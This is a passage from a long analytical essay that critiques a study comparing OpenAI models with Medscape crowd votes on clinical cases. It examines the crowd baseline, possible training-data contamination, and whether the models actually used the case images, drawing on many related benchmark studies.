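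They also show that on 25 questions, about 7% of the set, the leading option had less than 1.2 times as many votes as the runner-up. If the Yonsei set has a similar proportion of close votes, the "clinicians' answer" to around 100 of its questions won narrowly, and a somewhat different group of visitors might have chosen another option.

Noever's paper covers 183 cases with two questions each, which should make 366 questions, but Noever gives the total as 364 in one place and 361 in another. The percentages for the four levels of agreement add up to 98.3%, not 100%. Noever mostly calls the voters physicians but calls them students in one sentence, and did not verify either description.

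In that paper, Noever counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the crowd's favorite, even if the favorite was wrong. GPT-4o's 81.2% therefore measures agreement with the crowd and isn't comparable with the 88.4% in the Yonsei study. On the Yonsei questions, a flawless doctor would score only 85.0% by Noever's method, because the crowd was wrong on the other 15%. Noever found that agreement fell to 44% on the 25 most contested questions and treated this as a weakness of the models. That may be partly right, but when the crowd's favorite barely beat the runner-up, disagreeing with the crowd is weak evidence of a mistake.

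### Individual and pooled scores in other studies

The Image Challenge, a weekly quiz on the website of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, shows most clearly how much pooling adds in practice. Each question has a medical image, five options and sometimes a short description of the patient. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 945 of these questions and more than 85 million votes, about 90,000 per question.

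On average, 49.4% of voters were right. No question had more than 88% of voters right, and one had only 16%. Yet the most popular option was right on 858 of the 945 questions, or 90.8%. The ceiling formula would have given an upper limit of 95.4% for the average voter, almost twice the actual figure.

Kaczmarczyk and colleagues also tested nine AI models from 2023 and 2024. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, got 59.8%, which was 10 percentage points above the average voter but 31 below the majority answer. A vote among the four best models did no better than Haiku alone, perhaps because three of the four were Claude 3 models and made many of the same mistakes.

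Anyone can open the Image Challenge without logging in, so the identity of its voters is, if anything, even less certain than that of Medscape's. Their majority answer was still right nine times out of ten. This supports the idea that a large crowd's majority answer can be right despite many careless or unqualified votes.

A second source of evidence is the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases and diagnose each other's. Users type a ranked list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis) rather than choosing from answer options. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) studied 2,069 users' diagnoses of 1,572 cases. Most of the users were residents or fellows (doctors in specialist training). The researchers counted a list as correct if one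 of its first three diagnoses matched the case author's.

Individuals were right 62.5% of the time. To pool several people's lists, Barnett and colleagues weighted each person's first diagnosis 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓, then took the three diagnoses with the highest totals. Pooling two people's lists raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and pooling nine raised it to 85.6%. Groups beat individuals under every weighting scheme, though the schemes that ignored the order of each person's list were less accurate. The closest equivalent to a Medscape vote was a test in which each person contributed only one diagnosis and only the group's first choice counted. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points in that test.

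The makeup of the group mattered little. Fully qualified doctors working alone scored 63.9%, compared with 65.5% for residents and fellows and 55.8% for medical students. Groups of nine with no fully qualified doctor scored 82.1%. Specialists working alone on cases in their own field scored 66.3%, while groups of nine non-specialists scored 85.5% on those cases. A high pooled score is therefore poor evidence that the people in the pool are experts, and Medscape's 85.0% could have come from a crowd of mostly trainees.

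Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found the same pattern in a larger set from the platform, with 2,133 cases and 40,762 lists from physicians. Accuracy rose as they added physicians to a group, with smaller gains each time. They also gave the cases to five language models, and four did better than the average physician. All five models were older than o1, but on text cases at least, beating the average physician is much easier than beating a group.

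The study of the Spanish specialty exam by Benito and colleagues also reports both kinds of human score, though from different people. The average candidate got 56.6% of the questions right, compared with 92.6% for o1 and 94.3% for the panel of specialists. The candidates had a strong reason to try hard, because the exam decides who gets which training post, so low individual scores evidently don't come only from casual clicking. The 56.6% is based on 5,066 of the 13,711 people who sat the exam, those who submitted their answers to an exam-preparation company, so it may not be exactly right for the whole group.

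The panel had at least two specialists per field. They agreed on each answer through discussion rather than voting, within the same 4.5-hour limit as candidates. Their expertise, the discussion, and access to books and language models may all have raised their score, but it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. The Spanish health ministry later accepted objections to five of the text questions, and the study left those five out of its main results. On them, the panel matched the official answer twice, o1 four times and GPT-4o all five times.

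| Questions | Average individual | Pooled answer | How the answers were combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge | 49.4% | 90.8% | Most votes |
| Human Diagnosis Project | 62.5% | 85.6% | Weighted lists from nine people |
| Spanish specialty exam | 56.6% (candidates) | 94.3% (specialists) | Discussion |
| Medscape, Yonsei set | Unknown, at most 92.5% | 85.0% | Most votes |

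The gaps in the first two rows are 41 and 23 percentage points. If Medscape's gap were in that range, its average respondent would have scored between 44% and 62%. This is only a rough guess, because the quizzes differ in format and difficulty. If it is right, o1 beat the average respondent by more than 30 points, and GPT-4 Turbo, which scored below the majority answer, also beat the average respondent comfortably.

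### Is a crowd an accepted stand-in for doctors?

Jung and colleagues defend their baseline in two ways. First, they say they mainly wanted to show how quickly language models are improving, not to measure them against a definitive human standard. That is a fair aim, and the majority answer serves it well enough, because any fixed baseline will do for comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with o1. But the aim doesn't justify putting "versus clinicians" in the title.

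Their second defence is that other researchers have used majority votes by non-clinicians in the same way, and that the accuracy of such crowds "has generally been comparable to that of certified physicians". They cite one study for this and another for the claim that crowds are accepted as practical proxies in diagnostic benchmarking, but neither study supports them.

The first is *Crowdsourcing Participatory Evaluation of Medical Pictograms Using Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Yu, Willis and colleagues, 2013). Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Yu and colleagues paid about 100 Americans 30 cents each to type what they thought 20 pictograms, of the kind printed on medicine labels, meant. Two judges marked the guesses. With partly correct guesses counted as half right, the average pictogram scored 72.5%. Eleven people misread the pictogram for "take 1 hour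 before meals". Seven of them thought it meant taking the medicine with food, and four thought it meant an hour after meals.

Yu and colleagues were looking for badly designed pictograms. Nobody diagnosed anything, the guesses weren't combined into a majority answer, and no physicians took part. The closest they came to checking the crowd was comparing their results with a study of members of the public in Hong Kong. Much the same pictograms were hard to understand in both places. It is hard to see how this could show that crowds are as accurate as certified physicians.

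The second study does concern disease. In *Crowdsourcing as a Screening Tool to Detect Clinical Features* (2015), Mitry, Peto and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to look for signs of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in 127 photographs of the back of the eye. Experts had already classed 54 as abnormal and 73 as normal. The workers saw a short description and four example images, and 20 of them judged each photograph. The researchers ran the test four times, twice with any workers and twice with workers who had a good record on earlier tasks.

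The workers flagged 84 to 89% of the abnormal eyes, but also more than half of the normal ones. Mitry and colleagues summarized the results with the area under the curve, which is the chance that the judges find a randomly chosen abnormal eye more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The workers got 0.62 to 0.64, which Mitry and colleagues describe as lower than earlier expert results of 0.86 and higher. They suggest using crowds to screen large image collections for severe abnormalities, not as a substitute for doctors in a comparison.

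Their figures for the majority vote are worse still. Most workers were right about every abnormal eye, but about only 8 to 36% of the normal ones, depending on the run. Combining the two groups of photographs gives the overall accuracy:

| Run | Average worker | Majority of workers |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, any workers | 58% | 49% |
| First trial, workers with a good record | 61% | 63% |
| Second trial, any workers | 60% | 56% |
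| Second trial, workers with a good record | 58% | 47% |

Calling every eye normal would have scored 57%, higher than the majority vote in three of the four runs. Pooling made the result worse in those three runs because the workers shared a bias toward seeing disease and the vote magnified it. This is the same problem as in the malaria example, but with real data.

Jung and colleagues could have made a better case by citing the Image Challenge and the Human Diagnosis Project, where the crowds were good at the task and pooling their answers helped a great deal. Medscape's voters are probably much more like those crowds than like untrained workers looking at photographs of the optic nerve. But that is a reason to treat the 85.0% as a score that an individual doctor would find hard to match, rather than as a typical doctor's score.

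## Had the models already seen the answers?

Most of the 1,426 questions were on the open web before the training data cutoffs for GPT-4o and o1. If the training data included the questions or their answers, which AI researchers call contamination, the models could have answered some questions from memory instead of working out what was wrong with the patient.

Medscape's format makes contamination easy because the answer comes directly after the question. A program that copied the dengue case in page order would collect the woman's history, the five options and the correct diagnosis in one continuous passage.

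A user called hllj also posted a 29-megabyte file of Medscape cases, *medscape / dataset.json*, on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. In the file's copy of the dengue case, dengue haemorrhagic fever is labelled "true" and the other four options are labelled "false". These labels are stored with the question, ahead of the page that reveals the diagnosis, and they look like part of Medscape's own page code. If they are, a program that saved only the question page could have saved the answer too.

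The Hugging Face page doesn't show when hllj uploaded the file. It was online by 27 February 2025, but the training data of GPT-4o and o1 reportedly ends in October 2023, so the file may have appeared too late to be included. Nothing shows that OpenAI trained on it. The original Medscape pages are a more obvious source of contamination, because some had been online for twelve years by then.

### Removing the titles

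Jung and colleagues took two precautions. First, they removed titles and other identifying details from the prompts, but this probably did little to prevent recall. The title of the dengue case mentions the woman's age, bleeding gums, bruises and earlier fever, and the opening paragraph repeats all of these details.

The prompts kept the cases' exact wording, which is a much stronger cue for a language model than the author's name. Few other documents can combine the dengue patient's age, country, five children and exact platelet count with the same five answer options.

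The researchers could have disguised the cases more by rewriting them, for example by changing the woman's age, the order of her symptoms and the phrasing while keeping the medical facts intact. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) name two medical benchmarks from 2025, DyReMe and MedPerturb, that rework existing cases to reduce contamination. They object that the underlying cases are still old and that a language model doing the rewriting may add biases. Both objections are fair, but a rewritten copy of the Medscape set would still have been a useful check, because a model that relied on the original wording should do worse on the copy.

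### Before and after October 2023

The other precaution was to compare the models' accuracy on 1,219 questions from before October 2023 and 207 later ones. A model that had memorized the older cases should do worse on the later ones. Neither model's accuracy differed significantly between the periods (P = .646 for GPT-4o and P = .249 for o1), and Jung and colleagues concluded that any exposure had "minimal to no impact".

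That conclusion is too strong for GPT-4o, because 207 questions are too few to reveal a small effect. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two periods is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/1,219 + 1/207)),

where p is the model's overall accuracy. This gives 4.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.4 for o1. An observed difference smaller than that counts as "not significant", even if memory caused it.

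GPT-4o got 49 more questions right than the majority answer did. If memory explained that whole lead, all 49 would be among the 1,219 older questions, and memory would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those by 4.0 points. A comparison with a margin of error of 4.7 points would fail to detect an effect that size more than half the time. To explain o1's lead of 133 questions, the effect would have to be 10.9 points, which the comparison would almost certainly have detected.

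The article's text gives only P values for this comparison, but we can estimate accuracies from them. In a simple comparison of two percentages, a P value of .249 means the two periods differ by about 1.15 standard errors, or 2.0 percentage points for o1. The P value doesn't indicate which period had the higher score, so the table shows both possibilities.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate difference between the periods | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
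| Accuracy on the later questions, if lower than before | 87.5% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy on the later questions, if higher than before | 89.4% | 96.0% |
| Margin of error on the difference | 4.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Difference needed to explain the whole lead | 4.0 points | 10.9 points |

Even in the less favorable case, o1 scored about 92.6% on questions that appeared after its training data ended. With 207 questions, the margin of error is 3.6 points, which puts the low end at about 89%, still above the majority answer's overall 85.0%. GPT-4o's low end is about 83%, which is below it. These margins are slightly too narrow because some questions share a patient, but correcting them wouldn't erase o1's lead. Memory alone therefore can't easily explain o1's result, though it could explain GPT-4o's.

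### Were the later cases just as hard?

This reasoning assumes that the later questions were about as difficult as the older ones. Suppose memory added 5 points to o1's accuracy on the older cases, but the later cases were easier, which also raised its accuracy by 5 points. o1 would then score the same in both periods, and the comparison would not reveal the effect of memory.

The majority answer could have served as a gauge of difficulty, since people's votes don't depend on what OpenAI put in its training data. If the majority's accuracy rose by 5 points after October 2023 and o1's stayed flat, that would be a warning sign. In general:

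effect of memory ≈ (model's fall in accuracy) − (majority's fall in accuracy)

Jung and colleagues had the data for this calculation, but the text of their article gives no majority score for either period.

The older questions may not be comparable to the newer ones. The older set spans about 149 months, with roughly 8 questions a month, while the newer set spans about nine months, with 23 a month. Medscape may have started publishing more cases, or many older cases may no longer have been freely accessible when the researchers collected them.

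The difficulty of medical exams can also change over time. *PersianMedQA* (2025) tracked models' accuracy on Iranian medical residency exams from 2011 to 2024. The models did about as well on the 2023–2024 questions, which were too recent for most of their training data, as on older ones, but they did worse on the 2020 and 2021 exams. *PersianMedQA* attributes the dip to examiners setting harder questions during the pandemic, when students had more time to study. Someone who compared only 2019 with 2020 might have mistaken it for contamination.

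*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark built from newly published case reports and replaced twice a year. It also reports monthly scores for nine models on a private set of cases. All nine scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher in July 2025 than in the first half of the year, then lost 2.5 to 2.8 points in August. A change in the difficulty of the cases is the obvious explanation, although the shifts are oddly uniform for models whose scores range from 9% to 36%.

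Some of the later Medscape cases may not have been entirely new either, because a doctor who writes up a patient for Medscape may already have described the same patient in a medical journal. Many follow-up questions also test general facts. A model could have learned the answer to the question about second dengue infections from many pages about the disease, which is fair because doctors learn such facts from books too. Contamination is a greater concern for the 530 diagnosis questions, where recalling the patient can replace the reasoning that the question is meant to test.

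*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a study of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used a stricter version of the before-and-after comparison. The researchers generated 20 answers per case and calculated the share that included the correct diagnosis, so each case counted once. They then ran a permutation test, which shuffles the "before" and "after" labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. The test was one-sided because only a fall in accuracy after the cutoff would suggest memorization. They also calculated a confidence interval for the size of the fall.

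The Yonsei researchers could have done much the same with their five runs of each model. A one-sided test would have lowered the smallest fall that would count as significant for GPT-4o from 4.7 points to about 4.0. An effect that would account for GPT-4o's whole lead is about the same size as that threshold, so the test would have had about an even chance of detecting it. A confidence interval would have helped more, because it would have shown how much memorization the data could not rule out.

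### Tests built from new cases

Other researchers have looked for contamination by testing models on cases published after their training data ended. A pilot study by Wang and colleagues found one of the larger drops in scores. They divided case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, into five half-year periods from early 2023 to early 2025. AI models turned the reports into sets of questions, and the researchers kept 200 sets per period. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its training cutoff and nearly 10 points lower on cases from after it.

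The 10-point drop is in the share of cases for which a model answered every question correctly. Cases in the full benchmark have 4.69 questions on average. If a model were equally likely to get each question right, a score of 45% per case would correspond to about 84% per question, and 35% to about 80%. The drop would then be only about 4 points in per-question accuracy, the measure the Yonsei study used.

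The drop may also be partly luck. With 200 cases in each period, the margin of error on the difference between two periods is nearly 10 points. Physicians checked the questions in the main benchmark but not the pilot questions, so some periods may have had more faulty questions than others. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to both contamination and outdated knowledge. A model can fail on a new case because it never learned about a new treatment, even if it had memorized none of the old cases.

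Yan and colleagues used a larger set of cases, 2,756 from four online medical communities, all posted since January 2023. The models wrote free-text answers, and an AI grader checked them against criteria drawn from a verified physician's advice. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on the cases that were posted after their cutoff. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi-K2.

This understates the difference between old and new cases, because Yan and colleagues compared the new cases with the full set, which includes them. If a third of the cases were new for Kimi-K2 (an invented share), a drop of 3.99 points would mean a 6.0-point gap between old and new cases. But the 32 drops are not independent evidence, because the models' post-cutoff cases must overlap heavily, and an unusually hard batch would lower nearly every model's score.

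Yan and colleagues also tried to separate missing knowledge from other causes by testing six models on new cases from January 2026, with and without passages retrieved from medical sources. Qwen3-14B, a small model, scored 15.5% on the full set and 8.7% on the new cases, but retrieval brought it back to 15.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on the full set and 36.8% on the new cases, and retrieval raised the latter score only to 37.2%.

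A reference work can supply a fact that a model never learned, but not the memory of a particular patient, so the result suggests that much of Qwen3-14B's drop came from gaps in its knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also reported retrieval scores for older cases, since retrieval may help just as much with those.

Cases that were never online avoid most of these problems. The news article *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* describes a test of o1-preview, the early version of o1, on six never publicly released cases from a 1994 study. Its median score was 97%, and GPT-4's was 92%. Six cases are too few to rank the models, but the scores suggest that OpenAI's models can do well on patients they have never read about.

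### How much does exposure help?

A model may be unable to recite a question that was in its training data. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined models that researchers had trained further on medical question sets. When the researchers removed answer options from those questions, the models could regenerate only 14% to 21% of the missing options. Recognizing the right option on a list is easier than reproducing it, so having seen the questions could affect a multiple-choice score more than these percentages suggest.

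The Yonsei results also show that exposure alone isn't enough for a high score. Most of the cases were probably online before March 2023, the date of the GPT-3.5 Turbo version in the study, yet that model got 39% of the questions wrong. Exposure also doesn't naturally explain o1's lead of 84 questions over GPT-4o, because the two models have the same stated cutoff. However, OpenAI may have trained them on different material, and stronger models may retain more of their training data.

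*From Small to Large*, by Nananukul and Kejriwal, gives the best indication of how much memory might add to a score. They showed twelve models only the answer options from 2,576 medical questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. When they tested the judge, it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches.

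The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. Some of these reconstructions must be good guesses. Anyone who knows tropical medicine could guess from the five options in the dengue case that the patient has a fever and is probably bleeding. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore treat reconstruction as a sign of familiarity, not proof of memorization.

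On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. But each model answered most of the questions, between 56% and 71%, correctly without being able to reconstruct them. When the larger of two models from the same company was right and the smaller one wrong, the larger model was less likely than usual to be able to reconstruct the question. If better memory explained its lead, one would expect it to be more likely to do so.

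If a model is familiar with 26.8% of the questions and familiarity adds 7.4 points on those, its overall score rises by roughly 2 points. The effect of memory could be smaller, because questions that are easier to answer are probably also easier to reconstruct, or larger, because a model may have memorized an answer without being able to reconstruct the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested newer models on different questions, so the estimate may not apply to the Medscape cases. If it does, memory would account for more than half of GPT-4o's 3.4-point lead over the majority answer and about a fifth of o1's 9.3-point lead.

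## Did the models make use of the images?

Of the 1,426 questions, 917 included images, with 1,475 images in total. On those 917 questions, the majority answer was right 84.1% of the time, GPT-4o was right 88.3% of the time, and o1 was right 93.9% of the time. Jung and colleagues conclude from these scores that the two models can interpret X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans, and pathology slides. That doesn't follow, because a model can get an image question right without using the image, and the researchers don't report testing the models on the same questions with the images removed.

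Subtracting the image questions from the totals gives the scores on the other 509 questions.

| | 917 questions with images | 509 questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 84.1% (771 right) | 86.6% (441 right) |
| GPT-4o | 88.3% (810 right) | 88.6% (451 right) |
| o1 | 93.9% (861 right) | 95.1% (484 right) |

Both models did about as well on questions with images as on those without, and Jung and colleagues found no significant difference by the presence or type of image. The scores don't show whether the models read the images so well that these questions were no harder for them, or whether the written case usually contained enough to answer the question, so the images hardly mattered.

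### Pictures that repeat the text

In the dengue case, a model could ignore the photograph and lose almost nothing, because the accompanying text states that the woman has pinpoint bleeding spots on her arms and legs. The prompts also included captions, which can name the finding that the reader is supposed to spot.

GPT-4 Turbo's result shows that this wasn't rare. It received no images and still got 1,170 questions right. Even if it was right on all 509 questions that had no images, it must also have answered 661 of the image questions correctly, or 72.1%. The true figure is almost certainly higher, since GPT-4 Turbo must have missed some of the 509. If it did equally well on both kinds, it got 82% of the image questions right.

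### The missing run

The simplest control would be to give GPT-4o and o1 the same 917 questions with only the images removed. If o1's accuracy fell from 93.9% to, say, 75%, the images would have contributed a lot to its score. If it stayed at 93%, either the images contained nothing o1 needed or o1 wasn't using them, and its score would be very weak evidence of how well it reads scans. A further run without the captions would show how much they helped.

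Even a small effect would be detectable. Two runs of o1 on identical questions disagree on about 2 to 3% of them, or 18 to 27 of the 917, and most of those disagreements cancel out in the total score. A net loss of more than about 10 questions would therefore be hard to attribute to chance. The researchers had already run the whole set five times with each model, so one more run would have added little work.

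One weakness of deleting images is that some models refuse to answer when an image is missing. A stricter test replaces the image with one that supports a different option. If the model changes its answer to match the new image, it must be using the image. If its answer stays the same, it may be relying on the text, although that can be reasonable when a long case history strongly supports that answer.

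### Which o1 did the researchers use?

The article dates o1 to September 2024, which matches o1-preview rather than the full model. If the researchers used the preview, o1 scored 93.9% using only the text of the cases.

OpenAI's developer page for the preview, *o1 Preview*, marks images as "Not supported". Its page for the full o1 marks them as "Input only", meaning the model can accept images but not produce them. When OpenAI (2024) released the full version to developers that December, it listed vision among the features. Its table of test results includes two image tests, with scores for o1 and blanks for o1-preview.

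The article also suggests that the researchers used the December release, because it calls the model o1 throughout and cites a description of it accessed on 31 December 2024. The exact version name, o1-2024-12-17, would have confirmed this. The comparison of cases before and after October 2023 is unaffected either way, because OpenAI lists the same knowledge cutoff for both versions.

### Taking the images away

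Several teams have run the missing test on other medical questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) removed the images from the Clinical Challenge cases of the medical journal *JAMA* and from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the images in 60 questions from an Italian exam for doctors with blank placeholders.

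*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) used Japan's board exam for radiologists, and *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training* covers the country's exam for surgeons. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which pooled six question sets, including those from *JAMA* and *NEJM*.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o and for two later OpenAI models, o3 (a reasoning model like o1) and GPT-5.4.

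| Study | Questions | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 1,141 from *JAMA* | GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| | | o3 | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| | 743 from NEJM | GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| | | o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% |
| Felizzi and colleagues | 60, Italian exam | GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Hirano and colleagues | 233, Japanese radiology exam | GPT-4o | 51.9% | 48.5% |
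| | | o3 | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training* | 104, Japanese surgery exam | GPT-4o | 67.3% | 61.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 7,706 from six sets | GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 61.6% |

GPT-4o's two big drops are misleading, because it often refused to answer without an image and refusals were counted as wrong answers. On 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible without the image, it scored 3.4%, while guessing would have scored 20%. Felizzi and colleagues call GPT-4o's drop the strongest sign of visual grounding among their four models, but they also attribute its low score without images largely to refusals. Refusing may well be the right response to a missing scan, but it doesn't show that the model would have read the scan correctly. The other three models in the Felizzi study (GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) lost only 2.4 to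 8.5 points.

The way researchers remove an image can also affect a model's score. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. In the second case, models often described an image that didn't exist and based their answer on it. Across six sets of questions, three of them medical, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without any images.

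That share is less damning than it sounds, because some correct answers come from guessing. On five-option questions, a model that normally scores 80% would still score 20% by picking at random, which is a quarter of its normal accuracy.

Another experiment in *Mirage* gives a stronger reason not to infer from a high score that a model read the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same test, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Patterns in the wording can therefore be enough for a model to outscore specialists on questions about X-rays.

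### Real gains from images

Images do help some models. In the Japanese radiology exam, they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 59% to 70% and GPT-4.5's from 59% to 67%, both statistically significant gains. Hirano and colleagues left out the captions, so the improvement can't have come from the captions.

GPT-4o scored higher with images on both Japanese exams, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across the two exams, it got 14 more of the 337 questions right with images, or about 4 percentage points. Tests of this size can easily miss an effect that small.

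Other studies of image questions have had mixed results. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* tested four models on 200 questions and found that all of them did best when they had both the text and the image. *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions* used undergraduate exam questions and found that adding the images made no significant difference to either chatbot's performance.

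On the 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged to require the image, o3 got 37.7% right without it, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. Either the text contained more clues than the clinicians thought or the model remembered some of the questions. With the image, o3 got 61.7% right, a gain of 24 points that is hard to explain unless the model was getting useful information from the pictures.

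Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite, hiding the question text. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% with the answer options alone and 52.3% when it also had the image. It can evidently get a fair amount of information from medical images, even though it could answer most of the questions from the text alone.

### Swapping the images

Gu and colleagues also ran the stricter test, on 40 NEJM questions. They replaced each image with one that fit a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%. The researchers interpret this as a brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers.

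I̶t is better evidence of image use than they allow.

If o3 had ignored the pictures, it would have given the same answers after they were changed. It would then have chosen the old answer 76.7% of the time and scored at most 23.3% on the new one. It scored 52.5%, so it often changed its answer to match the new picture, though the text was unchanged. The same argument doesn't work for GPT-4o, which went from 36.7% to 41.7%, because its original score was too low.

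In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) made similar swaps with chest X-rays and yes-or-no questions. They tested eight freely downloadable systems, and four used the image, including one that received only the image. Those four changed 48 to 60% of their correct answers when the right answer for the new X-ray was the opposite. They also changed 18 to 26% when the right answer was the same, which a perfect reader would never do.

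One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Most of these systems are much smaller than OpenAI's models, so their scores can't be applied to o1. But they show that a model can accept images and use them only partly or not at all.

### What might o1 have scored without the images?

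There is little direct evidence of how well o1 reads images. In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, o1 did worse on the few image questions than on the text questions. It mistook a herniated disc for a spinal infection, and torn knee cartilage for a Baker's cyst, a fluid-filled swelling behind the knee.

The results for o3 give a rough range for how much o1 might have lost without the images. If o1 had lost 2.1 points, as o3 did on the *JAMA* cases, it would have scored 91.8% on the 917 Medscape questions, still far above the majority answer's 84.1%. If it had lost 13.9 points, as o3 did on the NEJM questions, it would have scored 80.0%, below the majority answer.

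The *JAMA* figure is probably the better guide to the Medscape cases. Clinicians who rated the question sets for Gu and colleagues judged the *JAMA* cases mostly solvable from the text, whereas the NEJM questions depend heavily on the image. Medscape's cases include pages of history, examination findings and laboratory results, so they look much more like the *JAMA* cases. GPT-4 Turbo's score of at least 72% without images supports this comparison. o1 led the majority answer by 9.8 points on the image questions, and most of that lead probably came from the text.

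## How much do answer options and complete case descriptions help a model?

Unlike a patient visiting a doctor, every Medscape question came with a short list of answers that included the right one, and a case description for which someone had already taken the history, ordered the tests and written up the findings.

The answer options make the dengue case easier to diagnose. All five are infections, so the reader can rule out acute leukemia. A doctor without the list would have to consider it, because leukemia can cause fever, bleeding gums, leg pain and low counts of all three kinds of blood cells. The list also includes dengue, so the reader can't overlook it.

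The complete case description probably helps a model even more than the answer options do, because it gives the useful findings on two pages. A woman who comes in with bleeding gums may not mention a fever that has already passed, and may mention a dozen things that turn out not to matter. The doctor has to ask about the fever, look at her eyes and palate, and decide to order a platelet count, clotting tests and blood cultures.

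The respondents had the same options and case text as the models, so the format doesn't obviously favor the models. It mainly limits how far the result applies to clinical practice. Still, the list of options could raise one group's scores more than the other's. It would help people more if it reminds them of diseases they had forgotten and models seldom overlook diseases, but it would help models more if they are better at recognizing an answer than at working one out.

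Jung and colleagues acknowledge that patients often give incomplete histories or omit critical information, and that current models aren't fully equipped to handle this. They recommend further studies with free-form questions and open-ended scenarios.

### What guessing adds

Lucky guesses explain very little of o1's score. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, where it is right 23.1% of the time. Then:

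score = k + (1 − k) × 0.231

If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, o1 knew 92.6% of the answers, compared with its score of 94.3%. GPT-4o knew 84.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo knew 48.8%. A model can guess better than this by ruling out implausible options first. But even if o1 could always narrow the list to two and guessed right half the time, it would still have known 88.6% of the answers.

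Counting every correct answer as something o1 knew is generous, because it includes any that o1 recognized on the list but would never have suggested unprompted. The Yonsei data can't separate those from answers o1 would have given without the list. Jung and colleagues split the questions by number of options, and o1 ranked first overall in each group, followed by GPT-4o and then the respondents. That is reassuring, but going from four options to five is a much smaller change than removing the list.

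### Replacing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how models answer when the correct option is removed. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was now the correct choice, which left 68 questions. In the other 32, presumably, one of the remaining options was now defensible.

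All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

The article gives two different results for GPT-4o. In the text, it answers 18 fewer questions correctly (a drop of 26 percentage points), but in the table the drop seems to be 25 questions (37 points). The smaller drop is more likely to be correct. The text and the table give the same three numbers for the third, fourth and fifth models but in a different order, and according to a footnote, the table is sorted from the smallest drop to the largest. Somebody probably sorted the rows without changing the model numbers. If so, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 61.8%.

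All twelve limits of the confidence intervals are multiples of 1/74, which suggests that the intervals come from a version of the test with 74 questions instead of 68. This hardly matters for the weaker models because their drops are so large, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

On an ordinary question, a test-taker only has to find the option that looks better than the others. To choose "none of the other answers", they have to be confident enough to reject every disease or treatment listed. People who are used to picking the best available option might also find that hard, so Bedi and colleagues are too strict when they argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same. No doctors took the altered test, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to models.

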